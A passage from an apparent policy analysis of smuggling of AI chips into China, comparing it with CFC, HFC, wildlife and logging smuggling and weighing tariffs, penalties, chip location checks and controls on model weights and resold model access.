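Substitutes do not end illegal trade if the banned product remains cheaper. Countries had agreed to stop producing CFCs by 2010, but measurements published in 2018 showed that emissions of CFC-11, used to make insulating foam, had been rising since 2012. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where EIA found foam manufacturers using CFC-11 because it cost less than the legal alternatives. Emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. Substitutes can also become contraband, as HFC-134a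 did in Europe once the EU limited HFCs.

Chinese chips have already replaced many of Nvidia's in China, making up 41 per cent of the country's AI server market in 2025, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). Nvidia's share fell from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent. Yet smugglers brought in roughly three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, because demand grew faster than the supply of legal imports and domestic chips.

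Old software slows the switch to Chinese chips, much as old car air conditioners slowed the switch to new refrigerants. A company that wrote its programs for Nvidia's chips has to adapt them first. But companies replace chips every few years, much sooner than most people replace cars, so the change could be faster once Chinese chips are good enough and plentiful.

A substitute chip has to meet a harder standard than a substitute refrigerant. Drivers only need their cars to stay cool, but AI developers want to keep up with rivals that may have Nvidia's latest chips, so Chinese factories have to catch up with a product that keeps improving. If they do, demand for foreign chips will fall and smuggling should shrink, but China will then have the compute that the American controls were meant to deny it. Substitutes are therefore less useful to Washington than the comparison with CFCs suggests,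 because HFC-134a ended the damage to the ozone layer as well as the smuggling.

### Licences, taxes and the 25 per cent tariff

In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to require licences for both imports and exports of ozone-depleting substances. An unlicensed shipment therefore breaks the law in both countries, and officials can compare the two countries' records, which makes smuggling riskier.

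It is hard to say how much the licences reduced smuggling, because CFC use was falling anyway. They did not end it, since EFCTC estimates that up to 14,000 tonnes were smuggled into developing countries in 2006. How well licences work also depends on what customs officers can check. Large amounts of HFCs got around the EU's quota because officers could not see whether an importer had any quota left.

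China does not require an American licence for chips that arrive there, so there are no Chinese licence records to compare with the American ones. The Chinese government's own approvals for H200s might reveal a discrepancy, but it is not obliged to share them. The licences that the United States now requires for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries are closer to the Montreal system, especially if those governments check what leaves their ports.

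The American tax on CFCs made smuggling more profitable, but it also gave owners of old equipment a reason to replace it, which eventually reduced demand for smuggled CFCs. A government that taxes a restricted product may therefore have to accept more smuggling at first in return for a faster switch to substitutes.

The 25 per cent tariff on H200s gave people less reason to smuggle. An eight-chip H200 server was listed in China at about $220,000, so the tariff would add about $55,000 if that price did not already include it. In late 2025, smuggled B300 servers sold in China for $50,000–150,000 more than in the United States. If smuggling adds a similar amount to the price of an H200 server, buyers would save little or nothing by avoiding the tariff.

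The tariff would also have deterred few buyers. With a price elasticity of 0.5, a 25 per cent price rise reduces purchases by about 11 per cent, and Chinese buyers were already paying 50 per cent above the list price for H200 servers on the black market. On $2.4 billion of sales, the government would collect up to $600 million, some of which might otherwise have gone to smugglers. Becker and colleagues favour taxes over bans partly because taxes raise revenue. But revenue does not limit what a Chinese developer can do with the chips, so the argument is much weaker for a security control.

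### Penalties and the resources to impose them

American law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal export, and up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations. The table shows how a fine of twice the American price for each seized server would change the share of servers a smuggler could lose and still break even, ignoring transport costs.

| Date | Server | Break-even seizure rate without a fine | With a fine |
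|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | 33% | 14% |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 9% | 3% |
| April 2026 | B300 | 45% | 21% |
| Late November to early December 2026 | B300 | 82% | 60% |

In late 2025, a smuggler facing such fines would have lost money if the authorities seized more than one server in 30. A year later, smuggling would have stayed profitable under the same fines even if half the servers were seized. Fines deter more when the price gap is small, but a successful crackdown widens the gap. Governments therefore have to keep increasing the risk to smugglers as prices rise, or reduce demand while they crack down.

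Many smugglers are also hard to punish. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that American controls still apply when a foreign company resells a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security can fine that company, but a criminal case depends on extradition. Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew about the diversion, but they must investigate warning signs, such as an order that makes no sense for the customer's business.

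Investigations are slow. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged two people with shipping chips through Singapore and Malaysia, in exports that allegedly went back to October 2022, according to Rajaraman and colleagues. Avellar and Grunewald say the Bureau has a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and they think the $450 million the Trump administration requested for it for the 2027 fiscal year would still not be enough. The request is about 4 per cent of the $11 billion trade that SemiAnalysis identified for 2026, and the money has to cover controls on many other products.

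Enforcement is more promising for chips than for wildlife because chip smuggling is more concentrated. The Supermicro case accounts for half of the compute on Epoch AI's list of known diversions, so breaking up one organisation can remove a large part of the supply. Epoch AI thinks the recent cases may reduce smuggling. Arresting one elephant poacher has no comparable effect, especially where many people are poor enough to take the poacher's place. *African elephant poaching rates correlate with local poverty* also links poaching from 2002 to 2017 to national corruption. Indonesia's 2005 campaign showed that enforcement can sharply reduce illegal logging, but it needed a government willing to act against powerful people.

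### Checking where chips are

Officials cannot tell from a customs form whether a server stayed in the data centre it was meant for. Avellar and Grunewald rate several checks that governments or private auditors could introduce within about a year.

| Check | Expected effectiveness | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export paperwork | Low | Whether an American company sold directly to a prohibited buyer |
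| Video inspection | Medium | Whether the declared chips seem to be in the data centre |
| On-site inspection | High | Whether inspectors can find the chips and confirm that they work |
| Random return requests | High | Whether the owner can produce a particular chip within a day or two |
| Timed location check | High | Roughly where a running chip is |

Return requests can reveal a large diversion from a small sample. If a share d of an operator's chips is missing and officials ask for n chips at random, the chance that they ask for at least one missing chip is:

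1 − (1 − d)^n

If 10 per cent of a company's chips are missing, asking to inspect 30 chosen at random gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Data centres already remove faulty chips, at a rate of about nine a year for every 2,000 in one American study, so removing chips for inspection should add little work. Officials would first need a register of which company owns which chip.

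A timed location check uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, which is more than 2,500 kilometres from Singapore. Ordinary network delays make this distance estimate less precise. Rajaraman and colleagues propose building a 5G radio into the chip's package. In simulations, this reduced the variation in reply times to 2.6 milliseconds.

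Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a basic system would cost under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the network of servers. Even the top of the annual range is about the price of four smuggled B300 servers in Shenzhen in late 2026. Researchers have tested a simple version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing one that will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, as an option for customers.

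The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, but it was still a proposal when Avellar and Grunewald described it in September. The bill will lapse if it has not become law by the time the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

Avellar and Grunewald do not expect any one check to catch every smuggler. They recommend using timed checks to find suspicious cases and inspections to follow them up. The timed checks work only once a chip is running and connected, so they would not detect a diversion during shipping. They would also do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that Epoch AI estimates are already in China. A location check would not flag a chip in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company. For rentals, Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how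 much compute cloud companies supply to each customer, which they expect to be moderately effective.

A check that only reports a chip's location raises the risk for whoever diverted it. Under Rajaraman and colleagues' design, which nobody has built yet, the chip would also stop working unless it kept passing the check to renew a short-lived permission. A buyer in Shenzhen would pay little for a server that might stop working, so this would cut demand for smuggled chips as well as raising the risk for smugglers.

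### What would work for weights and resold access?

Governments have fewer options for controlling illegal trade in model weights. Supplying weights legally means letting people download the file, which gives up control of it. Licences and taxes work only if officials can inspect or charge for transfers, and a file may be copied without their ever getting the chance. Good open-weight models reduce demand for stolen ones. Enforcement can make the first theft or leak riskier and more expensive, but it can do little once copies are circulating.

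Resold access is easier to reduce because every request still goes through the developer. Besides selling legally in China, developers could narrow the price gap by limiting how much usage a subscription includes, although legitimate heavy users would also lose their discount. In the earlier example, a reseller charged 15 per cent of the official price and could get $4,000 of usage from a $200 subscription. If the subscription included only $1,300 of usage, the reseller would collect $195 and lose money even if the developer never closed the account.

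Identity checks instead raise the reseller's costs. If they added $100 per account in the original example, the share of accounts a reseller could afford to lose would fall from 67 to 50 per cent. Substitutes would help less, because Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to cost 70 per cent less to match the resold price of Claude Opus 5.5. Neither smaller subscriptions nor a licence for China would stop resellers who use stolen cards, because somebody else pays for their access.
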